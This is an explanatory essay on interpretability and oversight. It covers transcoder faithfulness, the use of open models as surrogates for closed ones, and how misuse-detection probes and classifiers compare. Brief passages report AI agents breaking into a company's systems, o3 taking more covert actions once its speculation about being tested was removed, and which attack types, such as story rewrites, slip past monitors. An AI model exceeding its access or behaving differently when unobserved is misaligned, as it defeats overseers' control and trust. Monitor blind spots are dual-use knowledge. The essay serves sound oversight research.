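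Discovery requires less fidelity. Suppose an SAE feature suggests that a model treats requests differently when they mention an audit. Researchers can check that by editing the prompts and running the original model, and the result doesn't depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. They can't check a missing feature this way. If no feature for deception turns up, the model may not represent deception, or the SAE may have left it in the reconstruction error, split it among other features, or missed it because it was rare.

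## Can a replacement give the same outputs by a different computation?

An SAE describes an activation that the model has already computed. To explain how the model gets from one activation to the next, researchers replace parts of it with transcoders, which compute a layer's output from its input. A transcoder can produce the same outputs as the original layer through different steps.

### From what a model represents to what it computes

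Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. A transcoder takes an MLP's input x and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

predicted output = W₂z + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As in an SAE, z lists the feature strengths, and training penalises them to keep few features active.

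Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this helps. Suppose an SAE feature for Polish surnames, found before an MLP, seems to activate another feature after it. The effect passes through many neurons whose responses depend on the rest of the input, so a test on one sentence can't show whether the link holds in others. Between two transcoder features, the direct effect is

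strength of the earlier feature × (its column of W₂ · the later feature's row of W₁)

The part in brackets is the same for every input, so researchers can read it from the weights.

Transcoders can also recover a layer's true components better than SAEs can. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and the closest learned ones was 52.6% higher for a transcoder than for an SAE.

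Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders to replace all the MLPs in two Anthropic models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. SAE features represent an activation, and a poor choice of features makes the model's computation harder to follow but doesn't misdescribe it. A transcoder implies a particular computation, which can differ from the model's even if every output is right, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list after different steps. Olah calls a match between the steps mechanistic faithfulness.

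### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example is a network that computes absolute values. Each output needs two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, because it is computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Most inputs are zero at any one time. A transcoder trained on this network learned almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then repeated one data point in the training data, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When this point made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that responded to it and produced the whole answer for it. The features for the first three positions shifted so that they no longer responded to it. The original network treats the repeated point like any other, so the new feature is not faithful to it. Real language models probably do memorise some repeated text, and a feature for memorised text would be faithful.

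A simplified version has three non-negative inputs. The faithful transcoder has the features ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃). The memorising transcoder has one feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), that writes to all three outputs, and three others, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), that each write to one output.

| Input | Correct output | Active features, faithful | Output, memorising | Active features, memorising |
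|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Memorising uses two fewer active features whenever (1, 1, 1) appears. If that is 5% of the time, it saves an average of 0.1 active features per input. This lowers the sparsity term of the training loss by the average saving multiplied by the penalty's weight, so doubling the repetition has the same effect as doubling the penalty. That fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and penalty determined whether such features formed. Memorising also causes errors on inputs like (1, 1, 0), but these hardly matter in training if such inputs are rare.

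### Matching the slopes

The two transcoders give the same output at (1, 1, 1) but respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first input rises by 0.01, the faithful transcoder's first output rises by 0.01 and its other outputs do not change, while all three of the memorising transcoder's outputs rise by 0.01. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of input and output.

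Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared differences between the transcoder's slopes and the network's. Here six of the nine slopes are 1 when they should be 0, so the penalty would be 6. Computing every slope of a real layer would take a lot of compute, but nudging the input in random directions and comparing how the outputs change estimates the penalty correctly on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three positions remained slightly distorted.

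Olah presents the method as preliminary and describes two problems with it. In one, a transcoder exploits a penalty on feature strengths by learning features with large weights and very negative constants. These features are barely active, so the penalty on them is small, but their slopes are steep. A penalty closer to a plain count of active features reduces the advantage of learning them.

A perfect match may also be undesirable. Language models seem to spread each feature over several neurons shared with other features, so activating one feature changes the layer's slopes for the others as a side effect. A transcoder that reproduced all these side effects would be harder to read.

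A replacement can also be scored by how closely its slopes match those of the original MLP. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared Jacobians in the 18-layer model and found that larger transcoders seemed to match the slopes less well. By design, a transcoder with 88 active features can respond to changes in at most 88 independent directions. An alternative that replaces the MLP with a few linear transforms at a time doesn't have this limit, and it matched the slopes substantially better.

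*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of their features were close copies of single MLP neurons. The other features did not match the MLP's Jacobian and varied more between training runs. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output better than a pruned set of its own neurons did, but the pruned neurons made a more faithful replacement model.

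### A step that disappears

An ordinary transcoder has to predict the output of one MLP from that MLP's input, which limits how far its computation can stray. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in which it drops a step. The researchers built a two-layer network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

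e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b false, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and in every other case e is 0. So one of e and f is 1 when a XOR b holds, and one of g and h is 1 when c XOR d holds. The second layer's only neuron combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its eight working features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. A hand-built feature of this kind is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 only when a and c are true and b and d are false. This feature can write e and g into the first layer's output and i into the second's.

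A circuit traced through this transcoder goes directly from the inputs to the answer, but the real network computes i from e, f, g and h, and deleting its second-layer neuron stops it from producing the answer. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer's output, also reconstructed the network perfectly, but it had to use the second layer and read the intermediate values correctly.

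The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues' version is proportional to

tanh(k × length of all its decoders joined into one vector × its strength)

where k is a constant and tanh is a curve that flattens out as it approaches 1. Joining four decoders of length 1 gives a vector of length √4 = 2. If k and the strength are both 1, one feature that writes to four layers costs tanh(2) = 0.96, while four features that write to one layer each cost 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05. Extra decoders are completely free in designs that only limit the number of active features.

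The researchers suggest penalising each decoder separately, so that one feature with four decoders would receive the same penalty as four features. They had not tried this. An informal attempt on Qwen 3 models made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in real models, their early features should account for a disproportionate share of the computation. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence on the predicted token came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily through the layers of per-layer transcoders.

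A cross-layer transcoder that works as intended should also look roughly like this. It is meant to represent a feature once, early on, when the model only repeats or strengthens that feature in later layers. In the Gemma comparison, different groups trained the transcoders, so other differences between the transcoders could also have contributed.

Gemma has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer transcoders, one group of features promoted forms of "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs. Suppressing the present-tense features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

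The steering result is good evidence that the verb features correspond to something the model can use. It doesn't show which account of the memorised licence is right, since nobody knows the true circuit. The researchers accept that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the per-layer transcoders would have added steps that the model doesn't perform.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar ambiguity. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The cross-layer circuit was much easier to read, but only the per-layer version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other.

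### Is it enough to predict the outputs?

Before transcoders became common, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that people can be misled about new inputs if they rely on a simplified model. The researchers trained small language models to close nested brackets of 20 types, then reduced the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that the model needed.

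Another simplification made the model attend to a single bracket at a time. This simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training. An auditor would have overestimated the original's abilities from this model and underestimated them from the previous one.

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic faithfulness means anything more than correct predictions on new inputs. Some care about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions, and would like to see the XOR replacement fail on inputs other than +1 and −1. But a replacement made from four hand-built features, like the one above, gives the same final answer as the network for all inputs between −1 and 1. The two can differ only outside that range. For example, with a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network gives 1 and the replacement gives 0.

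Others reply that two systems can agree on every input and still work differently. Repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school, for example, always give the same product. Intervening on the intermediate steps can distinguish such systems. Setting e, f, g and h to zero before they reach the second layer always makes the real network's answer 0, while the hand-built replacement still gives 1 whenever both conditions hold.

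Someone who just wants to forecast a model's outputs needs only correct predictions on a wide enough range of inputs. An auditor who wants to monitor or edit an intermediate step needs more, because the XOR replacement would suggest that there is no second step to monitor. Joshi and colleagues ask for both kinds of evidence, since they want explanations to predict when a model will fail on shifted inputs and which interventions would change its behaviour.

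### How researchers score replacement models

Dunefsky and colleagues measured faithfulness as the rise in cross-entropy when a transcoder replaces an MLP. Like loss recovered for SAEs, this measure can miss changes that cancel out.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a replacement chose the same next token as the original model. Their largest replacement for the 18-layer model did so 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder than one on ordinary text. Because the original was right on every token tested, the 50% is also the replacement's accuracy, and it does not show whether the replacement repeats the original's errors.

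Higher agreement wouldn't show that the replacement uses the same steps as the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement. The paper cites this to rule out a poor replacement as the reason it found no "extractive" circuits in that model. But the XOR replacement agreed with its network on 100% of inputs and still had no second-layer circuit.

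Circuits chosen for their task scores can fail in the same way. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tests a method that prunes a model down to a small circuit for one task. In a sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. The full model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% when both names had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits did well on the mixed-gender sentences but gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender ones.

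To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly by adding back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct and freezing the attention patterns at their original values. These changes guarantee the match, so it can't count as evidence that the two models use the same computation. Freezing attention also leaves some steps unexplained. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the traced circuit led back to the letter B but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

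Two further scores measure how much of a traced circuit depends on error nodes, which stand for the parts the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to each step that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight on important steps. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels all the way from prompt to output without passing through an error node. On one example prompt the scores were:

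| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably explains much of the large gap in the last column. If 80% of the input at each step is free of error, then 64% of the influence along a two-step path is free of error, but only 41% along a four-step path. Cross-layer circuits have shorter paths, averaging 2.3 steps against 3.7 on the Copenhagen prompt. A replacement that wrongly skipped a step would also score better, because its paths would be shorter.

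Interventions come closest to testing whether the replacement and the original model share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues deleted features one at a time on 20 prompts and recorded how much other features changed in the original model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the circuits' predictions. Some of this agreement is nearly automatic, because with attention frozen, fixed weights determine a feature's direct effect on the next one. Comparing the indirect effects is therefore a stronger test of the mechanism.

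They also made the same changes in the original model and the adjusted replacement, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, and larger cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse. The circuits therefore describe a feature's effect on the next few layers more reliably than its effect on the final answer.

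## Can an open model be studied in place of a closed one?

Building a transcoder requires the model's weights, which only the developer has for most frontier models. An outsider who wants to study the internals of such a model has to use an open one instead, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and hope that the findings also hold for the closed model.

### Why auditors need a stand-in

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds partial views, such as token probabilities or the model's written reasoning. White-box access covers the weights and all activations. Outsiders often get only black-box access. Companies resist giving more, citing trade secrets and privacy, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). After OpenAI agents broke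 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't query the main model involved.

Black-box tests can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the written speculation of OpenAI's o3 about being tested. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Outsiders can't edit a model's reasoning like this through an ordinary interface.

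Goyal and colleagues measured how much extra access to a model helps detect its lies. They trained lie detectors for four open language models, giving the detectors the reply text, then token probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. The hidden layer nearest the output helped a lot, and the layers further back added little. An auditor who can't access any of a closed model's hidden layers might try using an open model's layers instead.

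### Log-odds as a shared measurement

In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested how well eleven models could stand in for one another. They used four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The benchmarks were BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a blank), ANLI (deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and RACE (reading comprehension with four options).

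To compare open and closed models, they needed a number that an interface reveals and that also says something about the model's internals. They chose the log-odds. For BoolQ,

log-odds = ln P("true") − ln P("false")

Log-odds of 3 mean that "true" is about 20 times as probable as "false".

A language model computes a final activation z and takes its product with a fixed vector u for each token in its vocabulary. That product is the token's raw score, and

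ln P(token) = z · u(token) − C

where C is the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary. Nobody can work out C from the few probabilities that an interface lists. But C is the same for every token, so subtraction removes it:

log-odds = z · u(true) − z · u(false) = z · v, where v = u(true) − u(false)

The log-odds are therefore exactly linear in z, although the probabilities are not. If deleting a sentence from the prompt changes z by Δz, the log-odds change by

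Δz · v = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them)

A large change in the internal state z can leave the answer unchanged if the change is at right angles to v. Suppose u(true) is (1, 1) and u(false) is (−1, 1), so their difference v is (2, 0). With z = (1.5, 0), the log-odds are 3. Deleting one sentence moves z to (1.5, 10), which raises both scores by 10 and leaves the log-odds at 3. Deleting a different sentence instead moves z only to (0.5, 0), but lowers the log-odds to 1.

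### Four levels of fidelity

| Level | What it compares | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | Both models' log-odds on the same prompts | Token probabilities |
| Attribution fidelity | The change in both models' log-odds when the same part of the prompt is deleted | Token probabilities |
| Mechanistic fidelity | Internal quantities, such as the length of Δz, its angle to v, or attention | Both models' internals |
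| Cross-level fidelity | The surrogate's internal quantities and the target's changes in log-odds | The surrogate's internals and the target's token probabilities |

On tasks with two answers, every score is a squared correlation, r², so any perfect linear match scores 1, even if the two models sometimes give different answers. For example, a surrogate whose log-odds are always 2 below the target's has an r² of 1, but it gives the opposite answer whenever the target's log-odds are between 0 and 2.

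Mechanistic fidelity here means similar internal quantities, which is weaker than the step-by-step match that Olah calls mechanistic faithfulness.

### Results on BoolQ

Chlenski and colleagues ran 3,270 BoolQ prompts and deleted each sentence in turn, including sentences in the instructions and the question. The table shows the median r² across pairs of models.

| Measure | All pairs | Open model with closed or hosted model |
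|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Attribution fidelity, deleting sentences | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Attribution fidelity, deleting single words | 0.168 | 0.130 |
| Attention in both models | 0.904 (open models only) | Not measurable |
| Surrogate's attention against target's attributions | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Prediction fidelity was higher than sentence-level attribution fidelity in all 55 pairs. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall in attribution fidelity, since repeated runs implied a ceiling of at least 0.913 for every pair. Deleting the question moves almost any model away from its answer, so two models' attributions can partly match even if the models respond differently to the passage. Shuffling attributions among sentences with the same role, on prompts where the models gave the same answers, still left an r² of 0.175, which is the floor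 for this comparison. On passage sentences alone, the floor was only 0.017 and the observed median was 0.404, so the models' answers depend partly on the same evidence.

Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it gathers information. The open models attended to nearly the same sentences, but this is weak evidence of shared reasoning, because their attention predicted almost none of another model's attributions. That comparison is a little unfair to attention, which is never negative, whereas a sentence can push the answer towards "true" or "false". When compared with only the size of the attributions, average attention reached 0.20, or 0.14 on passage sentences, where the length of Δz reached 0.43. A surrogate's internals can therefore partly indicate which sentences matter to the target, but attention gives almost no idea of which way those sentences push the answer.

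An auditor who can see a closed model's token probabilities can measure attributions directly by deleting sentences from its prompt, so a surrogate is needed there only to save money. The auditor does need a surrogate to study the model's internals, but the closed model offers no direct way to check those findings.

### Agreement on the answer

Chlenski and colleagues report that models give the same answer but often for different reasons. However, part of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons comes from pooling prompts with different correct answers.

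Suppose two models' log-odds of answering "true" average +4 when the correct answer is "true" and −4 when it is "false", with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 2. If the two answers are equally common, each model's log-odds have a variance of 16 + 4 = 20 and their covariance is 16, so the correlation is 0.8 and r² is 0.64. This correlation arises only because both models usually get the answer right, so among prompts with the same correct answer, r² is zero.

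Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o had a pooled prediction fidelity of 0.66, which fell to 0.42 and 0.35 within the two classes. The medians over all pairs show the same effect:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs where prediction is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
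| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Attribution fidelity barely falls when measured within a class because an attribution is the difference between two log-odds from the same prompt, so the offset between classes cancels. The reversal in the last two rows also needs some caution, because keeping only correct answers cuts off one side of each model's range of log-odds, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

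The pooled prediction fidelity of 0.718 mostly measures agreement on the answer, and the gap between it and the attribution fidelity of 0.451 is poor evidence that models share conclusions more than reasons. Still, 0.451 is low for anyone who wants to use one model's explanation to explain another. Pooled prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because it ranked the 55 model pairs in nearly the same order as attribution fidelity did (rank correlation 0.94).

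### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

Fidelity varies widely between prompts, which an average doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly the answer from Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, and guessing did so 29% of the time. On the other prompts, Qwen's most influential sentence matched GPT-4o's 47% of the time. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence didn't help identify where the two models would match.

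The method worked mainly for "true" answers, which a single sentence in the passage often states outright. A "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal.

It also worked badly on errors that the two models didn't share. Across six target models, when the target and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, their top sentences matched on 66–80% of the top-third prompts, compared with 40–49% when the target was wrong and Qwen was right. An auditor using Qwen to find out why GPT-4o fails would get little help with the failures that Qwen avoids.

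### What the study leaves open

All four benchmarks have a short list of possible answers, and log-odds have no obvious equivalent for an essay or a long agent session. Deleting sentences is also only one kind of intervention. When the researchers instead replaced the instructions on the hardest part of ANLI, average prediction fidelity was 0.48, but r² for the resulting changes was only 0.09.

The study left out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family because their interfaces hide token probabilities. The interfaces of the included closed models listed only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other could drop off the list. The BoolQ analysis skips those cases. For pairs with GPT-4.1, this typically excluded about a quarter of the deletions, mostly ones where a hosted model was very confident.

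### Explanations that carry over

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. Explaining 50 GPT-4o answers with LIME, the local surrogate method, can take 50,000 queries and cost over $100, so they ran LIME and a similar method on small open models instead. They then tested how well the resulting explanations predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs. The explanations from the small models had over 90% of the fidelity of those made by querying GPT-4o itself.

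That figure isn't comparable with an r² of 0.45. Liu and colleagues used only open models that had passed a screening test with a 90% threshold, and only inputs on which both models gave the same answer. They also scored answers rather than changes in confidence. An explanation can score well on that measure if most alterations don't change the answer.

In a more informative, practical test, they used the explanations to decide which worked examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts without losing more than a tenth of its performance. On average across eight tasks, they could cut 55% of the examples using borrowed explanations, 60% using GPT-4o's own, and 46% by deleting at random. The borrowed explanations therefore achieved 92% of the reduction that GPT-4o's own did, but only about 65% of the improvement over random deletion.

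### Do internal findings transfer?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists whether conclusions transfer between model families as an open question. The best evidence since then that they do comes from *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026). Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues ran the same prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They used this map to transfer a direction that makes the first model refuse requests, and compared its effect on the second model with that of the second model's own refusal direction.

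Across 100 pairs, a map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data raised this to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics recovered 2%, and random directions recovered at most 1%. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if two models correspond linearly on the map's data, a direction carried from one to the other is wrong only in the part that the data don't cover.

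Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found the opposite for four small models. Training on insecure code had made them insert code into unrelated answers. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed code from between 21 and 51 of 115 answers, while random directions did almost nothing in three of the four models. Directions mapped from another model removed code from up to 46 answers, but random directions did about as well in that test, so the result does not show that the transfer worked. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the layers and the data used to build the maps, and it is hard to say which difference matters most.

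A property can also be readable in many models without influencing what any of them does. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before correctness became readable and 0.274 in the later ones. A probe that predicted whether one model's answers were right was 66% accurate on other models, only slightly above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the information the probe used changed at most 5.5% of answers. Untrained networks were more similar to one another than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so high similarity may reflect architecture more than learned reasoning.

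Circuits may be even harder to transfer between models, since they don't always carry over between versions of the same task within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of circuits for different versions of the same task, and only 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions.

None of the positive results on directions applies to closed models, because fitting a map requires the target's activations. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), in which translated steering directions came within 5.6 points of native ones, also requires them. These methods could save work for a developer, or for an auditor with white-box access. There is a related obstacle to tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that stand-ins of a different size still worked if their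 architecture was similar, but could do much worse if the target's architecture was unknown, as it often is for a closed model.

An open model can also read a closed model's output. *AgentDecept* (2026) runs transcripts of AI agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trains probes on its activations to detect falsification, concealment and equivocation. The two models don't need similar internals, because the probes detect signs of deception in the text. But they can't detect a lie that leaves no sign in the text, and Goyal and colleagues note that existing lie detectors fail especially often on such lies.

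## What does an unfaithful surrogate cost oversight?

An open model that reads a closed model's transcripts doesn't need to resemble the closed model, but an open model that auditors study to learn how the closed one works does. The cost of a mismatch depends on what people do with the surrogate. Oversight has four main uses for surrogates:

- Substitution: a cheap monitor runs in place of an expensive one. A mismatch does harm if people approved the cheap monitor because the expensive one had passed their tests. If they test the cheap monitor itself, on the kinds of input it will receive, only its accuracy matters.
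- Explanation: people use an account of a model, such as extracted rules or a traced circuit, to approve the model or repair it. A mismatch does harm if it affects their decision, as with the surrogate that made a biased lender look fair.
- Training signal: a reward model stands in for human judges while another model trains. Training favours whatever the reward model overrates, which is how overoptimization happens.
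- Second opinion: a second monitor checks the same transcripts as the first. A mismatch can help, because a monitor that repeats all of the first one's errors adds nothing.

### Two monitors that each catch 90%

Suppose monitors A and B each catch 90 of the same 100 harmful transcripts, with k caught by both. Each then catches 90 − k that the other misses, and together they catch 180 − k. That total can't exceed 100, so k is between 80 and 90.

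| Caught by both | Caught by A but missed by B | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 81 (independent errors) | 9 | 99 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a company audits A, decides that its 10 misses are tolerable, and then relies on that audit to run the cheaper B. B will miss up to 10 of the cases that the company counts as caught. B still catches 90 overall, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. The damage depends on which cases get through. For example, A might miss vague questions while B misses detailed requests for help with a nerve agent.

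If the company runs both monitors and acts when either raises an alarm, the same 10 cases become a benefit. The second and third columns of the table rise together, so whatever makes B a worse substitute for A also makes it more useful alongside A.

Two monitors also raise more false alarms than one. If each flags 1% of harmless transcripts, the pair flags between 1% and 2%. A fair test therefore sets the pair's threshold so that the pair flags no more harmless transcripts than one monitor alone.

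An unfaithful surrogate can weaken oversight in four ways: its errors can be concentrated in rare cases, it can lose information, it can lead people to aim repairs at the wrong cause, and it can give false assurance. Researchers have measured the first two, but the case for the other two rests mostly on argument and hypothetical examples.

### What developers have published about their monitors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One uses probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other uses prompted Gemini models, which cost over 10,000 times as much. The selected probe and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58% of short attacks. Running both would catch all the short attacks if the two had no misses in common, but no more than running one if they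 missed the same attacks.

On other kinds of attack, the surrogate and the model have different miss rates. The difference between those rates is the minimum share of attacks on which they disagree.

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Smallest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% | 0% |
| Very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% | 3.03% |
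| Conversations that turn malicious | 26.25% | 13.51% | 12.74% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 6.33% |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% | 21.81% |

The probe would be a poor substitute for Flash on the rewritten attacks but a useful complement to it on the jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Flash. The cascade had a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars. It can beat Flash only if the probe does better than Flash on the prompts it classifies alone, so the probe's infidelity to Flash was an advantage here.

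These findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in Gemini. The main evidence was the probes' accuracy against labels for each kind of prompt. That is the right evidence for this use, because Google tested the probes themselves and didn't rely on their resemblance to Flash.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first trained Anthropic's probe by distillation, using the soft labels of a much larger classifier that detects requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ordinary labels worked about as well, so the probe gained little from imitating the larger classifier.

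They then tested pairs of monitors on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, setting every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The best pair was the probe and a small language-model classifier. Pairing that classifier with an even smaller one helped much less. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the small classifier's was also lower than that between the two classifiers' scores. Rank correlation is a published measure of fidelity, and here the low value counted in the probe's favour.

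In the full system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the classifier, and the system averages the two scores. Anthropic ran it for a month in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the scores. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The probe provides a second check only on the exchanges it escalates to the classifier. The classifier does not process the other 94.5%, so nothing corrects the probe if it misses a harmful exchange among them. The probe's low threshold, which produces about 110 escalations for every refusal, makes such misses less likely.

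Cunningham and colleagues describe the system as ready for production. There is strong evidence that it needs less computation, about an eighth of what their previous two-stage system used, but weaker evidence that it protects better. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous system. At the previous rate, they would have expected 1.7, so finding one is consistent with no improvement.

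Developers can also publish direct evidence of fidelity. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier called WildGuard instead of human judges to decide whether a model refused a request, and all its refusal rates depend on that classifier. The paper compares WildGuard with three human annotators on responses to 450 prompts. WildGuard agreed with the human consensus 96.3% of the time, while a search for typical refusal phrases agreed 90.0%. The comparison leaves out responses on which the annotators disagreed, so it doesn't cover the hardest cases.

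### Errors concentrated in rare cases

Before settling on their design, Kramár and colleagues tested a standard attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the tokens of a prompt. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts full of computer code. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks. The probe still had a slightly lower combined error, 3.53% against 3.71%, on a score that gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. A developer who chose by that score alone would have picked the probe.

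Averaging over a whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which lowered its miss rate on long prompts to 3%. Training the standard probe on long prompts lowered its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

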